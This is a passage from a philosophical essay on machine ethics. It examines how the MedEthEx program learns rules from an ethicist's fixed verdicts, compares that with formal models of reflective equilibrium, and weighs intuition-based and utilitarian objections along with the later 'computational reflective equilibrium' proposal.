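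Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model in which both sides can change. It represents a person by a set of commitments, which are the claims the person currently accepts, and a theory meant to systematise them. The model rates each combination on three qualities:

- **Account**: how well the theory fits the current commitments.
- **Systematicity**: how much the theory covers with few principles.
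- **Faithfulness**: how close the current commitments are to the initial ones.

The overall rating is a weighted sum:

rating = (*a* × account) + (*s* × systematicity) + (*f* × faithfulness)

The model first picks the theory that does best on account and systematicity, given the commitments. It then picks the commitments that do best on account and faithfulness, given that theory. It repeats these steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. According to DebateLab@KIT's project page *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, the process always reaches this point.

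A simplified example shows how the model could overturn a verdict. It uses the four verdicts in the journal article and the one imagined above, that the doctor should accept the frightened man's refusal. The team's finished rule matches four of the five. In this example, account is the share of current verdicts that the rule matches, and faithfulness is the share of original verdicts that the ethicist keeps. The published model uses more complex measures, based on the logical relations between sentences. The weights here are 0.5 for account, 0.3 for systematicity and 0.2 for faithfulness. Systematicity makes no difference at this step, because the rule stays the same.

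| Verdict on the frightened man | Account | Faithfulness | Total without systematicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep "accept" | 0.8 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Change to "try again" | 1 | 0.8 | 0.66 |

Changing the verdict gives the higher total, so the rule prevails. If account had a weight of 0.2 and faithfulness 0.5, keeping the verdict would score higher, with 0.66 against 0.60 for changing it. MedEthEx behaves as if no gain in simplicity or fit could outweigh faithfulness.

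Beisbart and colleagues argue that this kind of mutual adjustment can improve a person's commitments. The result still depends on the weights, and a stable result need not be morally right. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a later technical report, uses simulations of four versions of the model, with many settings and starting points, to examine how much these choices matter and how well the process makes commitments consistent.

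To work like this, MedEthEx would have to treat its verdicts as provisional, and recording the ethicist's confidence in each would help. It would also need a measure of simplicity to weigh a rule that has an awkward exception against a simpler rule that contradicts one verdict. The wide form would require more, including rival theories and relevant facts. For instance, evidence about how often a second conversation changes a patient's mind might lead an ethicist to reconsider whether doctors should keep trying.

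### Does the learned rule support Rawls's method?

Anderson and colleagues write that finding a plausible principle in this way "lends credence" to Rawls's method. The argument would be strong if the method could easily have failed, but the program was likely to find some rule whatever the ethicist believed. There are 16 possible sets of verdicts on the four patients in the journal article. For ten of them, clauses made of minimums can produce a complete and consistent rule. (This count uses the published scores and is not the team's.)

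One of the ten belongs to an extreme paternalist who would try again with all four patients. A single clause fits those verdicts perfectly:

supersedes(A1, A2) if beneficence favours A1 by at least 1

Under this rule, health workers should challenge every refusal of a treatment that could have some benefit, including the religious patient's. It is simpler than the rule the team published. The method works equally well for both ethicists, so a successful search shows that an ethicist's verdicts are consistent, but not that they are right.

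The team could answer that its principle is plausible and the paternalist's is not. Most bioethicists would agree, but they would be relying on their own judgments about cases like the religious patient's, and the team used such a judgment to train the program. The principle would have to pass Rawls's other tests to gain further support. Ethicists who had not helped to train the program could discuss the principle, apply it to refusals that they find difficult, and see whether it ever persuades them to give up a verdict.

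The result gives Rawls modest support. He admitted in 1951 that nobody could know whether a successful explication of moral judgments exists. The team found a short explication that fits a few verdicts on one kind of dilemma, which is the sort of limited progress he hoped for.

### The objection from intuition

Hooker and Kim think machine ethics should not rest on intuitions at all, because an intuition is not an argument. Experiments have found that people's moral intuitions vary with irrelevant features of the situation, and Hooker and Kim see no evidence that ethicists do better. They also think relying on intuition defeats the purpose of building ethical machines. One of the main reasons for developing self-driving cars is to remove human error, so it makes little sense to build unreliable human judgments into them.

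Their evidence about ethicists is indirect. They acknowledge in a footnote that the review they cite is about whether ethicists behave as they say people should, not about ethicists' intuitions. A 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is better evidence. It found that the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect.

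Defenders of reflective equilibrium can accept and use these findings. Someone who learns that the order of two cases affects verdicts can reconsider them in reverse order and discard any verdict that changes. Wide reflective equilibrium also requires arguments, so it does not treat intuitions as final.

MedEthEx has no such defence. If the ethicist judged the cancer patient differently because she had just considered the man with the facial growth, the program would build that effect into its rule. At most, it can expose an inconsistency when no rule fits all the verdicts. So the objection is stronger against the program than against the method its authors said they were following.

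The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker. A machine can avoid the accidents that drivers cause when they are tired, drunk or distracted, but people still have to decide what counts as driving well. Similarly, a program could avoid an exhausted doctor's mistakes while still relying on an ethicist's careful judgment about what the doctor should have done.

Hooker and Kim propose instead to derive rules from the consistency of an agent's reasons. Their generalisation principle requires that people could still rationally expect their reasons to hold if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Suppose a thief takes a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, the shop would lock up the watches and he could no longer get away with it, so the theft fails the test.

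This approach also needs some judgments about cases. In another of Hooker and Kim's examples, an ambulance driver uses the siren to reach a meeting with his boss. If his reason is only that he is late for this kind of meeting in heavy traffic, the act passes the test, because the situation is too rare for the city to crack down on it. Hooker and Kim avoid this result by requiring agents to state their reasons as generally as they really hold them. The driver would presumably also use the siren for other urgent errands, and that broader plan fails the test.

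They argue separately for the requirement, on the grounds that a narrower statement would misdescribe the driver's reasoning. But they also use a small piece of reflective equilibrium when they point out that the misuse of the siren would pass without the requirement, and take for granted that this would be the wrong answer.

Hooker and Kim's last complaint is that the Andersons' system is no help when ethicists disagree, although the Andersons hope that machine ethics will lead to breakthroughs on such questions. The Andersons reply that setting out the features of a dilemma and their intensities may resolve a disagreement or at least show what it is about. This is plausible when people use the scores to structure a discussion. Two ethicists might find, for example, that they agree about the harm a patient faces but not about whether his decision is fully autonomous. But they would have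 to hold that discussion themselves, because the program needs a single verdict before it can learn.

### The objection from utilitarianism

The Andersons prefer a theory of several duties partly because it "allows for needed exceptions". Lucas and Comstock reply in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* that this may beg the question. People make exceptions to general principles in everyday life, but a moral theory should settle whether those exceptions are justified. Anyone who takes the exceptions as data has already decided against utilitarianism.

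HedonMed, the utilitarian program they propose, would search for actions with good enough consequences. At first it would give much the same advice as the Andersons' programs, because it would start from values set by experts. When it lacked time or information, it would use ordinary moral rules as rules of thumb. As it learned more about what makes patients happy, its advice could depart from those rules. It would generally respect autonomy, since people are happier when they feel in control of their lives, but it would override even a fully autonomous decision in the rare cases where welfare required it.

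The charge does not hold against reflective equilibrium itself. A utilitarian principle could pass Rawls's fourth test if people who compared it with their verdicts gave up the verdicts rather than the principle. Wide reflective equilibrium also requires them to consider the utilitarian's arguments before they settle on a view.

The utilitarian objection does have some force against MedEthEx. The team rejected utilitarianism because it conflicts with intuition, and then trained the program on verdicts that could not change. If utilitarians are right that a doctor should keep pressing the religious patient, the training cannot reveal it. But the program isn't biased against utilitarianism in particular, because its answers depend on which ethicist trains it, and it would learn a utilitarian's verdicts just as readily if they were consistent enough.

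Lucas and Comstock are open to a similar charge, because they say at the outset that they assume consequences determine what is right. They also agree that a moral theory should begin with considered judgments, and ask where else one could begin.

Their own theory needs some adjustment of this kind. They define a good enough decision as one that makes some people happier without causing anyone unhappiness. They later say their theory would let a doctor leave Paul in tolerable pain so that Peter can have the medication he needs to survive. This causes Paul some unhappiness, so the definition rules it out. Most people would keep the verdict and change the definition.

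Lucas and Comstock disagree with Rawls about what a firm moral judgment is evidence of. They would have HedonMed avoid any decision that people would find "wildly inhumane", because people might then switch it off. On this view, people's reactions are facts for the program to plan around. For Rawls, if competent people reach a judgment calmly and still hold it after hearing the arguments against it, that is a reason to think that a theory which contradicts it is wrong.

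The utilitarian philosopher Richard Brandt denied that believing something firmly makes it any more credible. Defenders of reflective equilibrium answer that the credibility comes mainly from the process of criticism and revision, in which starting judgments can be rejected. This answer doesn't apply to MedEthEx, because the program always keeps its starting judgments.

### Reflective equilibrium as a shared project

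The Andersons later endorsed a version in which verdicts can change. They co-wrote *Computational ethics* (2022) with Awad, Levine and others, including John Mikhail and Tae Wan Kim, one of the critics discussed above. The article proposes a "computational reflective equilibrium" between moral principles written in a form a computer can use and moral intuitions measured in representative samples of experts and the public. When a principle and an intuition conflict in a test case, people have to reflect on the conflict together and then change or abandon one of the two.

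Their main example is the allocation of donated kidneys. Suppose an algorithm gives priority to patients in better general health. This seems reasonable until researchers test it and find that it disadvantages poorer patients, who tend to have more illnesses. The designers would then change the algorithm, and ethicists would have a new consideration to add to their principles. The revised principles would go through the same process.

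People can also revise their intuitions. Many do not know how much pain and inconvenience dialysis involves, and learning about it may change their view of who should get a kidney. Awad and colleagues suggest that designers could aim for what the public would believe without such ignorance, bias or confusion. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a bias, and experts and the public do not always agree about that. For example, a German commission on self-driving cars ruled out using victims' ages to decide whom to save, while surveys found that people were typically willing to spare the young over the old.

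The article lists inductive logic programming as one of several techniques for balancing conflicting values, so a program like MedEthEx could supply candidate principles for people to examine. But the article is a research plan and the kidney example is hypothetical, so it does not show that such a process would reach agreement.

Awad and colleagues also warn that matching patterns in human judgments is not enough when a new situation has no close precedent. This applies both to MedEthEx and to language models trained on moral verdicts, such as Delphi. Training adjusts these systems to fit the verdicts but never revises the verdicts. A language model that can discuss cases could also point out that two of an ethicist's verdicts conflict and give reasons for changing either one. The ethicist would still have to decide which reasons are good.
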